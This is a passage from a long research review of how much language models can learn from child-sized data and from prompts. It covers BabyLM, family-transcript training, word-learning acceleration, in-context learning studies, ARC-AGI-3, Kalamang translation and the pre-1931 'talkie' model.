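In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers set these limits in words, not tokens, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains. They supply a corpus, but entrants may use other text. In the corpus for the second round, 58 per cent of the words were transcribed speech, and half of that speech was conversation with children.

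The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "The dogs near the gate are barking" and "The dogs near the gate is barking". Researchers multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the successive tokens of each sentence, and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score roughly 90 per cent, and the combined judgement of 20 paid raters scored 96.

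*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from the first three rounds with others trained on similar amounts of text. GPT-BERT, from the 2024 round, had the highest BLiMP scores, with 81 per cent after 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Most of what it learned about these sentences therefore came from the first 10 million words. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, only predicts the next token and reached 75 per cent after 100 million words.

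The organisers' report on the first round, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), credits most of the gains to changes in the network's architecture, its training objective and the preparation of the text. Many entrants arranged the text from simple to difficult, as children are supposed to experience language, but only one got a significant improvement. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between scores and the amount of computation used in training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that this correlation was weaker a year later and that some entries outperformed the best methods of earlier years.

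Computation matters partly because a model can go over the same text repeatedly. The organisers set no limit on this in the first two rounds, arguing that people can also return to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for this comparison. Since 2025 the organisers have limited models to ten passes, so a model with a 100-million-word training set can still process 1 billion words.

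For 2026 the organisers added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese together (*BabyLM Turns 4*, 2026). Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, report that their model ranked first in this track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They achieved this partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This is useful engineering, but it doesn't show that as much language as a child hears is enough, because the model that prepared the text had presumably learned from far more. The track's best English BLiMP score was 80.75 per cent on 6 May, according to a leaderboard snapshot in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

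A model can do well on grammar without learning the way people do, so the 2026 evaluation, described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), also compares models with people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words. Mayer Martins and colleagues ran earlier versions of these comparisons on several small models and found that every correlation was below 0.1.

### Sentences that children rarely hear

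Linguists are interested in BabyLM because it bears on the poverty of the stimulus, an argument Noam Chomsky made famous. The sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complicated rules. Chomsky concluded that children must start with innate constraints specific to language. If a network without such constraints learned the rules from as much language as a child hears, it would be a counterexample.

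English questions are the standard example. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the boy who is tall happy?" A learner who had heard only short sentences might conclude that the first "is" always moves, and say "Is the boy who tall is happy?" That rule relies on word order, while the correct one depends on the structure of the sentence. Children rarely hear sentences they could use to learn which rule is correct.

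BLiMP mostly covers more common constructions, so Bazin and colleagues also looked at studies of rarer ones. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on PoSH-Bench, a set of pairs built around examples like Chomsky's. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words brought no further improvement. Other models, trained on about 10 million words of family conversation, scored barely above chance on sentences like "Which letter did she burn without reading?", where "which letter" is the object of both verbs. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words.

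Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models haven't refuted Chomsky's argument, but that the failures don't prove him right either, since a different network might succeed. They compared only scores, and a network may represent more grammar internally than its scores show.

They also found that the kind of text made surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of family conversation got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, although in another study a mixture of text aimed at children worked better than Wikipedia. The entry that won the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech to children. Bazin and colleagues reason that realistic input should help the networks if they learn as children do, so networks and children must be computing different things. This inference is weaker than their point about Chomsky, because they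 also cite a study of Tsimane children, who live in a community of foragers and farmers in Bolivia and hear very little speech addressed to them. If children can learn language with so little of it, a network's ability to do without it is not evidence that the network learns differently.

### Twenty families

BabyLM varies the models and keeps the text much the same. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead varied the text. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children between 6 and 36 months old. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of families, and one on all 20 together. They repeated this with four network designs and five random starting points for each.

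They tested grammar with sentence pairs made of words that children know. For word meaning, they compared a model's judgements of which words are similar with people's. A third test measured whether a model extends the properties of a category to a new member with an invented name, and a fourth whether it can tell plausible events from implausible ones. The results for one design, a GPT-2 network with 124 million weights, were typical:

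| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (%) | Word similarity (correlation) | Inherited properties (%) | World knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,094 | 55.2 | 0.05 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| The largest family | 725,600 | 58.1 | 0.04 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| All 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1 | 0.15 | 50.5 | 50.1 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the three tests reported as percentages. With more text, the models' grammar scores improved steadily and their word similarity scores improved a little, but they learned almost nothing about categories or the world.

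The researchers also trained models on 10 to 200 million words of simple dialogues between children and adults, generated by GPT-4. All four scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. Feng, Tan and Frank suggest that the invented dialogues may cover more varied subjects than real talk at home. But even the smallest set of dialogues was also several times larger than all the family transcripts combined. Models might start to learn about the world from real conversation if they had more of it than anyone has yet recorded.

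Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, the researchers examined 175 features of the transcripts. The features that most often predicted good scores included how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other and how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech are. Psychologists have similarly found that children seem to benefit from varied words and complex sentences as well as from the quantity of speech. But with so many features and only 25 sets of training text, some of the links between features and scores could be accidental.

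All of these models were trained on much less language than the children heard. By Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, the largest family's transcripts amount to less than six weeks of what a child hears, and the average family's to about a week. Because the cameras recorded only a sample of each child's life, differences between the models may reflect which hours a family happened to film as well as how its members talk.

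The families also filled in vocabulary checklists about every three months, so the researchers could compare models with children. They calculated the age at which half the children say each word, and tried to predict it from how well a model predicts that word. Children tended to learn words earlier if the models predicted them better. But none of the models, including those trained on 24.5 million words from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children, predicted the ages better than a count of how often each word occurs.

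### Accelerating returns

Children learn their first words slowly. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank wanted to know whether children learn more from each word they hear as they get older, or whether they gather enough evidence to learn many words at about the same time.

He used checklists from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had marked the words their child said on at least three occasions. In Frank's model, the probability that a child says a word is

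P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age t, in months:

θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H

Here ξ is the child's efficiency at 18 months and H is a constant for the number of waking hours in a month. The odds of saying a word are proportional to t^κ. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the amount of language the child has heard, so each new word heard counts as much as each earlier one. If κ is greater than 1, later experience counts for more, which is what Frank means by acceleration.

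If a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a certain word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13 per cent with κ at 1 and 78 per cent with κ at 12.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse. Under that model, children would not learn some of the words on the checklist until age 21, though nearly all the real learning took place before age three. Frank also predicted later checklists for 371 Norwegian children from their earlier ones. With five earlier checklists, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92 per cent of the children. The data were too sparse to measure an individual child's acceleration reliably.

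He trained GPT-2 networks on 24 million words from CHILDES, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how quickly each checklist word became predictable during training. On the same scale as κ, the values clustered around 1. Because a network goes over the same text many times, he also trained 180 networks from scratch on amounts from 0.5 million to 24 million words, and again found no acceleration. The same estimation method gave values of about 10 to 13 for the children's data, after correction for averaging across children.

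The networks' progress followed a simple law. If D is the amount of text, the average loss on the checklist words was

loss = 2.94 + 312 × D^(−0.32)

in natural-log units. No amount of text brings the loss below 2.94, because language is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of the text removes about 20 per cent of the rest, whether the network goes from 1 million words to 2 million or from 12 million to 24 million. The same proportional gain therefore costs more words every time.

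This contrast matters for lifelong learning because a learner who builds on earlier concepts should get faster. A child who knows "dog", "cat" and the idea that animals have names needs little help with "ibex". Frank calls this "learning to learn", and points out that children use known words, grammar and guesses about a speaker's intentions to work out new words. If this explains the acceleration, children under three already build on what they know in a way that the networks do not.

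But the acceleration may have other causes. Young children's memory and processing speed improve quickly, and some of that would happen whatever they had learned. Frank also discusses an earlier model by Mitchell and McMurray, in which each known word makes other words easier to learn. In their model, this help changes the timing of vocabulary growth but can't produce acceleration unless the difficulties of the words already allow for it. Frank doubts that parents cause the acceleration by talking more or by matching their speech to the child's level. In four sets of recordings, the amount of speech children heard barely changed with age.

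The checklists are also imperfect, because they record the words a child says. Toddlers understand many words before they can pronounce them, so part of the acceleration may come from getting better at speaking. Predicting a word is a different achievement from saying it, even when both are measured on the same scale. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Larger models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt, which networks trained on 24 million words are unlikely to have. Frank's result shows that word learning doesn't accelerate in ordinary training on a child-sized amount of text, but it leaves open whether a model the size of GPT-3 learns new words faster because of the ones it knows.

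### Pictures and feedback

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a small sample of one child's experience contains enough information to connect some common nouns with the objects they name, which is the kind of connection Harnad thought symbols needed.

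Adding images to the training data has helped less with language itself. The BabyLM organisers added a track for images and text in 2024, and no entry beat their baseline models. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* describes image-and-text models that did beat earlier ones. But it also confirms that such models tend to do worse than text-only models on tests of language alone, and it tries to fix this by averaging the weights of both. Sight may still help children learn to talk, since most of the tests use only text and concern grammar, where a picture of a dog is little help in choosing between "is" and "are".

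Conversation also gives children feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small GPT-2 network write stories, which a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated for readability, coherence and creativity. They used the ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning. After pretraining on 90 million words and 1 million words of this practice, the network wrote stories that were rated higher than those of a network pretrained on 500 million words. Its grammar scores hardly changed in the main experiment, but its score for keeping track of objects in a story rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent.

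The saving of 410 million words is less impressive than it sounds because the network was trained on rewards from the same teacher that gave the final ratings. That teacher had also learned from trillions of tokens. Parents also know far more than their children, but they learned to talk from far less language than the teacher did.

### What the models can show about children

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026) replied to critics of their article arguing that language models can teach linguists something about language. The exchange, in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, covered many of the difficulties that also arise in experiments that train models on as much language as a child hears.

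Several critics thought the number of words was the wrong comparison. Futrell and Mahowald report that Andrew Lampinen argued that internet text is less diverse than what children learn from, and that Ben Ambridge argued that children's input is richer though it contains fewer words. Futrell and Mahowald largely agree, and want more experiments that vary the amount and diversity of the data. *Baby Scale* gives the critics some support. Children in the 20 homes were learning a great deal about the world, but hardly any of it could be recovered from the transcripts, perhaps partly because the transcripts were small.

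Other critics objected that models go through different stages from children as they learn a language. Futrell and Mahowald answer that even a learner unlike a child can reveal how language learning is possible at all. Frank's study, published a few months later, precisely measures one such difference. It is consistent with their answer, but it counts against using a network's progress during training as a stand-in for a child's.

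The longest disagreement was about innate structure. Futrell and Mahowald argue that children's innate preparation for language may consist of mild preferences, many of them useful for things besides language, and needn't be strict grammatical rules. They don't claim that models prove children are born without any such preparation. Some critics replied that a learner with only mild preferences would learn impossible languages, ones that break the rules all human languages seem to follow, as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald point to an experiment by Kallini and colleagues (2024), in which every impossible variant of English was harder for a network to learn than English itself. They also cite a study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one, so the ability to learn such languages doesn't distinguish machines from people.

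Bazin and colleagues say the BabyLM results don't justify treating Chomsky's argument as refuted, and they name an earlier version of Futrell and Mahowald's article among the works that treat it that way. The disagreement is partly about which models count as evidence. A frontier model has learned English grammar without strict innate rules, so a learner with trillions of words doesn't need such rules. Chomsky's question is whether a learner with 50 million words needs them, and answering it requires models trained on that scale.

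One network that learned the hard constructions from as much language as a child hears would show that strict innate rules aren't needed, but a network that fails shows only that its particular design and training aren't enough. Futrell and Mahowald describe a case where changing the training objective changed what networks learned. Networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned an incorrect rule based on word order, but when Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic objective, the networks learned the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure. Bazin and colleagues note that this experiment didn't use text aimed at children.

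Another approach is to prepare a network before it learns language, as evolution may have done for children. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or patterns generated by simple rules, and then on the BabyLM text in three languages. After the most helpful kinds of preparation, the networks needed only about 60 per cent as many tokens, including those used for preparation, to reach the same loss as an unprepared network. But their scores on the language tests didn't reliably improve, and preparing a network with English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than music or grammars did.

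## Learning something new from the prompt

Frank's small networks got no faster at learning words as they read more, but networks of that size probably can't learn much from a prompt. GPT-3 appeared to learn from prompts easily, and critics soon asked whether it was learning anything. The examples in a prompt might teach a model a new task, or they might only show it which of its existing skills to use. A model that could only choose among existing skills couldn't build new concepts on other new ones. Researchers have therefore looked for material that a model can't have seen in training, such as reversed labels or a language that hardly appears on the web.

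### Teaching a task or locating it

Within days of GPT-3's announcement, the blogger nostalgebraist complained in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) that Brown and colleagues had hardly looked into whether the model could learn something new from its prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples added little. The arithmetic tests were even more puzzling, because every prompt contained 50 worked sums. Anyone who can add needs far fewer. The model could learn almost nothing from the fiftieth sum that it couldn't learn from the first 49, unless the task might be an operation that matches addition 98 per cent of the time.

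GPT-3's success at ordinary sums also has two possible explanations. It might have learned arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, in which case the examples in the prompt only indicated which task to do. Or it might be able to learn any formal system from examples, including a fake arithmetic in which the plus sign means something else. The second ability would be remarkable in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had it.

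Telling a model which task to do takes very little information. If it could do a million tasks and assigned them equal probability, 20 bits would be enough to pick one, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A few examples easily supply that much information, but not enough to teach a whole language.

A year later, the same blogger returned to GPT-3's French translations in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), an unfinished draft whose claims the blogger no longer fully endorsed. It describes experiments by another blogger, janus, who noticed that GPT-3 often failed completely when the prompt contained no examples. The model might print a blank line or repeat the French sentence. Such failures score close to zero and lower the average, even if the other translations are good. The experiments suggested that when GPT-3 did attempt a translation, it did about as well without examples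 as with them.

Once the instruction was clear enough, extra examples made no difference. A single example could even make the result worse, because GPT-3 sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence. If janus was right, much of the rise from 21.2 to 39.2 that Brown and colleagues reported came from making the request clear, and little came from an improvement in GPT-3's French.

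nost also pointed out how badly a prompt can measure what a model knows. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT, a network 500 times smaller. Either all those extra weights had added little, or the prompts were failing to bring out GPT-3's abilities. A model trained to continue text has no reason to show its best work, and will imitate a writer who makes mistakes if the text seems to call for one. So a low score on a prompted test may mean only that the prompt was unclear.

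One of the tests by Brown and colleagues used material that was certainly new. They made up words, defined them, and asked GPT-3 to use them in a sentence. To "do a farduddle", for example, means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these crazy farduddles". It succeeded in all six attempts. Psychologists give children similar tests, and nostalgebraist couldn't understand why Brown and colleagues had stopped at six when they had tested far duller abilities at length. But a farduddle is only a new name for a familiar action, so GPT-3 had to connect the word with concepts it already had, as people do with the banana hat.

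*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested the value of the examples in a prompt by replacing their correct labels with random ones. A typical prompt of this kind contains 16 short texts with labels, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". With random labels, the examples no longer showed which reviews deserved which label, yet the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. This suggests that the models did not rely on the examples to learn how to tell good reviews from bad ones. The examples helped by showing which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how the prompt was laid out.

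Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt's examples, so that praise was labelled "negative" and criticism "positive". Small models kept giving the usual answers. The largest ones, such as Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, often followed the examples, so they scored far below 50 per cent when the researchers marked them by the labels' ordinary meanings. Large models also did better than small ones when the labels were arbitrary, like "foo" and "bar".

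These two results are compatible. A model does best to ignore random labels and rely on its pretraining, because the labels follow no rule. When labels are reversed, large models can follow the reversal even though it contradicts what they learned earlier. That counts against the view that examples only ever help a model locate a task it already knows. But the rule amounts to "give the opposite answer", and it depends on a distinction between praise and criticism that the model already had.

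### Rules without names

A fairer test of learning would use rules that nobody has a name for. Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021), in *Think Big, Teach Small*, generated such rules with a programming language that has only seven instructions. Each program reads a string of 0s and 1s from a tape and prints another string. The learner sees a few inputs with their outputs, but not the program, and has to predict the outputs for new inputs.

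One of their programs is "o+oo". The instruction "o" prints the symbol at the current position, and "+" changes that symbol to the next one in the cycle 0, 1, dot, where a dot counts as blank. If the input starts with 0, the program prints 0, changes it to 1 and prints that twice, which gives 011. If the input starts with 1, the program prints 1, changes it to a dot and prints two blanks, which leaves just 1. The learner first sees one example, in which 0 becomes 011. Most people can't guess from this what 100 becomes, but two more examples show that 10 becomes 1 and 001 becomes 011.

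For the first examples, the researchers looked for the smallest set from which a learner that always prefers the shortest program would find the right one. They then added two more examples, and finally another three. At each stage, each participant made five predictions for each of eight rules, for a total of 120. Thirty volunteers answered the same questions as GPT-2, GPT-3 and two systems designed to infer programs from examples.

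The largest GPT-3 model had the highest average at every stage. People did about as well as GPT-2. GPT-3 also tended to get the same questions right and wrong as people did, more so than most of the other systems. The human scores may underestimate what people can do, since the volunteers were unpaid and had to work through 120 questions about strings of digits. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that their volunteers did worse than the people whose writing GPT-3 had learned from.

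Eight rules are a small sample, so the researchers tested the largest GPT-3 model on another 300 rules, without a human comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions by the number of instructions in the program.

| Examples in the prompt | 1–2 instructions | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | 37.0 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Two more | 47.0 | 38.6 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
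| Another three | 75.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 | 22.4 |

GPT-3's average rose from 18.4 to 43.4 per cent as it saw more examples. The layout of the prompt stayed the same, so this gain is hard to explain by GPT-3 just recognising the kind of task. It must have been getting some information about the rules themselves. But it got most of the longer rules wrong even with all the examples, and did worse on rules that contained a loop, in which the program repeats a step until some condition holds. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues suspected that larger models would have the same trouble with complex rules, and that a different kind of network might be needed.

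Many people could explain the simpler rules in words, which gave them one clear advantage over GPT-3. The researchers tried many prompts but never got a good explanation from the model. This matters because a model that can apply a rule but not write it down can make little use of it as part of the next rule.

GPT-3 could also follow a pattern too readily. If Mary's father has five daughters and the first four are Lucy, Anne, Alice and Jane, the fifth must be Mary, and GPT-3 usually answered correctly. When the first four were named Ba, Baba, Bababa and Babababa, it answered "Bababababa" instead of "Mary".

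In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported more success for GPT-3. They compared a later version of the model with university students on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles such as working out what "i j k l" should change to if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of the puzzles, but did worse on longer problems in which a story suggests the solution to a practical task.

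The ordinary alphabet appears many times in any large collection of text, so in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and asked the same kind of question. If "b" and "u" trade places, for example, the letter after "t" is "b", so "q r s t" should change to "q r s b". People did almost as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

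Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at for reasons that had little to do with analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them. They explain how a model with the right tool could succeed, but Lewis and Mitchell were also right in their main point that the models of that time depended on the familiar alphabet in a way people did not. Both sides tested models from before 2025, and all their puzzles use the idea of "next in the list", which neither the models nor the people had to learn from the prompt.

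### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, learners have to get their own evidence by acting, whereas in a letter puzzle the experimenter chooses the examples. Each environment is a small game on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to work out how the game works and what counts as winning by trying moves and seeing what changes. Later levels keep the earlier mechanics and add new ones. The designers left out language and cultural symbols, so the games rely mainly on basic notions like objects, shapes and movement. According to the foundation, people can solve every environment.

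The score depends on how quickly the player learns as well as on whether it wins. Under the rule published at launch, a system that finishes a level in *a* actions, where the human baseline is *h*, earns

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 earns 25 per cent for that level and one that takes 200 earns 1 per cent. A system that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 per cent, so a score of 63 per cent doesn't have to mean that the system failed to finish a third of the games.

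At the release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. That model's successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent. The foundation obtained the July and September scores on games it doesn't publish.

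On the same day GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game by describing the screen, passing on the model's moves and controlling how much of the earlier play stays in the context window. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's model, while its Provider Adapter harness let GPT-6 Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context. The foundation treats the Standard score of 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure for comparison with earlier models. The model's weights were the same with both harnesses, so the 37-point difference doesn't reflect any improvement in the model.

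The higher score is still relevant to lifelong learning, since people may use notes too. A long game produces more history than a model can conveniently use, so a system has to keep what it has learned about the rules and drop the rest. The two scores suggest that much of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty on the Standard harness came from how its past observations were handled. Someone comparing whole systems could reasonably take the 99.9 per cent seriously, as long as they gave competing models equally good software.

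ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence so far that a model with fixed weights can learn something unfamiliar from its own actions. It partly addresses the doubts about GPT-3 and GPT-4, since a system can't play efficiently just by recognising the format of the task. It also addresses part of Sutton's complaint, because the model acts and then responds to what happens. However, developers have had months to train models on similar games, including those the foundation made public, so some of the improvement may come from general skill at this kind of game, learned in training.

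The games also differ from Byrnes's thought experiment about learning linear algebra from a textbook in the prompt. Their mechanics build on one another over a handful of levels, and each part is simple enough for an untrained person to discover quickly. A field of mathematics has a much longer chain of concepts, and students take weeks to learn the first few. A model could therefore play every game perfectly and still run out of layers halfway through a textbook.

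### A whole book in the prompt

An experiment with Kalamang comes closer to learning from a textbook. Fewer than 200 people speak this language, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and almost nothing on the web is written in it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models passages from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, entries from a word list, and translated sentences, then asked them to translate. This was nearly the experiment the evolution analogy requires, in which a model has to learn a language from the prompt alone.

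The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang on chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Early models could fit only selected passages into their context windows. In 2024 Google put the whole grammar, the word list and several hundred translated sentences into the much longer window of Gemini 1.5, and reported translations about as good as that person's.

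A grammar book contains many translated sentences as well as explanations, and Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the translated sentences. A small conventional translation model, fine-tuned on those sentences, did about as well as a language model with the book in its prompt. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical, especially when the researchers condensed it into a short list of the language's features.

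That finding matters for Byrnes's prediction because a mathematics textbook teaches largely by explanation. A student who remembered only the worked examples would struggle with a new kind of problem. If the models of 2024 gained little from explanations of Kalamang grammar, we should be cautious about expecting them to learn a whole field from explanations. But better models may make better use of explanations, and examples may help more with translation than with other tasks.

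Kalamang is also new in a different way from linear algebra. Most of its words name things that a model trained on English already has concepts for. A model that understands "fish" only has to learn the Kalamang word for it. Learning such words doesn't count as cumulative concept learning, because the definition excludes concepts that the model already has under other names. Some of the grammar may be unfamiliar, but linguists describe it in terms they also use for other languages.

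CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in 2026, tries to test models on content that is itself new to them. Experts wrote 500 long contexts containing invented, altered or very specialised material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an unfamiliar system, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. The tasks include applying rules, following procedures and finding regularities in data. Each task has nearly 17 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass.

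The ten models in the original study solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1, the best, solved 23.7 per cent. A model could understand most of a document and still fail a task by missing one requirement, so these percentages don't measure how much of the material it learned. The models also predate most of the advances of 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

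CL-bench tests newer content than the Kalamang task does, and it is closer than ARC-AGI-3 to studying a text. A fictional country's laws can depend on each other in ways that a model has never seen. But the laws are made of familiar elements, such as taxes, courts and penalties, and most people could start applying them after one reading. By contrast, Byrnes's textbook would explain each unfamiliar concept using other unfamiliar concepts.

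### A model that stops at 1930

Researchers can give a model something new to learn by leaving existing knowledge out of its training data, rather than inventing new material. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a network of 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose the date because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. The model, talkie, shouldn't know anything about digital computers, so a programming language gives it something new to learn from the prompt.

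Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Any difference in results between the two models must therefore come from the training text. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra would have shown only that talkie is small.

Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, as expected, since many of the questions concern events after 1930. Removing those questions roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from the subjects people wrote about before 1931 and partly from errors in scanning old pages. In a separate experiment, a model trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by hand. Simple automatic cleaning raised this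 to about 70 per cent.

The programming test used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. The prompt contained a few other Python functions as examples. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, whose training data included plenty of code, but the old-text models improved slowly with greater size and more training.

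Every correct solution was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a cipher, moving each letter five places along the alphabet so that "a" becomes "f". Talkie had to write the function that decodes the message, and did so by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

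Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but people had been writing about ciphers long before 1931, and schoolchildren already learned that subtraction undoes addition. Talkie would have needed to learn only how to express these familiar ideas in Python. With 100 attempts per problem, a model that often made small changes to the code in its prompt would also sometimes make the right change by chance. Success on the first attempt, or on several related ciphers, would be better evidence of understanding.

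Some text from after 1930 leaked into the training data, which makes the experiment less clean. A collection of old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, or a recent document with the wrong date. The researchers trained a program to detect anachronisms and removed the documents it flagged, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues found that it had also learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

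Talkie's poor results suggest that it had seen little code in training, even though some later history had leaked into its data. It is also worse at predicting later text in general. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the basic version of talkie needs 1.138 bits per byte to predict text from before its cutoff and 1.605 for text from after it. Its ignorance of programming also shows in conversation. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it for an SVG, a picture written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860".

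The version that Willison talked to was trained further to hold conversations. During this training, recent Claude models rated its answers and took part in practice dialogues. This gave later knowledge another way to enter the model, even though the researchers tried to base the training on old etiquette manuals and cookbooks. The base version, which didn't have this training, is better for experiments on learning.

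The one-line limit seems to fit what Byrnes would predict. A longer program requires several new ideas to work together, such as a variable that changes inside a loop, and talkie never managed that. But the result is weak evidence for his argument about layers, because a small model trained on badly scanned text could fail for many reasons. Talkie is weak even on its own period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test about the past, its basic version scored 20.3, against 98.2 for Google's recent Gemini 3.7 Flash.

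Talkie also had no textbook to explain what a variable or a loop was. It just saw randomly chosen functions. Few people could learn Python that way either, though no human volunteers tried it. Fine-tuning has taken talkie much further. After training on 100,000 records of programming work, it solved 4.48 per cent of a set of real software problems, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. Its modern twin solved 5.75 per cent after similar training, according to Featherless' *talkie web coder*. So pretraining on old text doesn't prevent the network from representing what it needs to write longer programs, at least once its weights can change.

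An experiment closer to Byrnes's would put a programming textbook in the prompt of a model like this and ask for programs unlike any in the book. It would also need a comparison group of people with no programming experience, and thorough enough checks for leaked code to show that the concepts were probably new to the model.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September their page still listed it as a future release, and the September test *Chronologic* used the 13-billion-weight version. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The textbook experiment would also need a model with a context window long enough to hold a book.

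## How concepts are reused and combined inside a trained model

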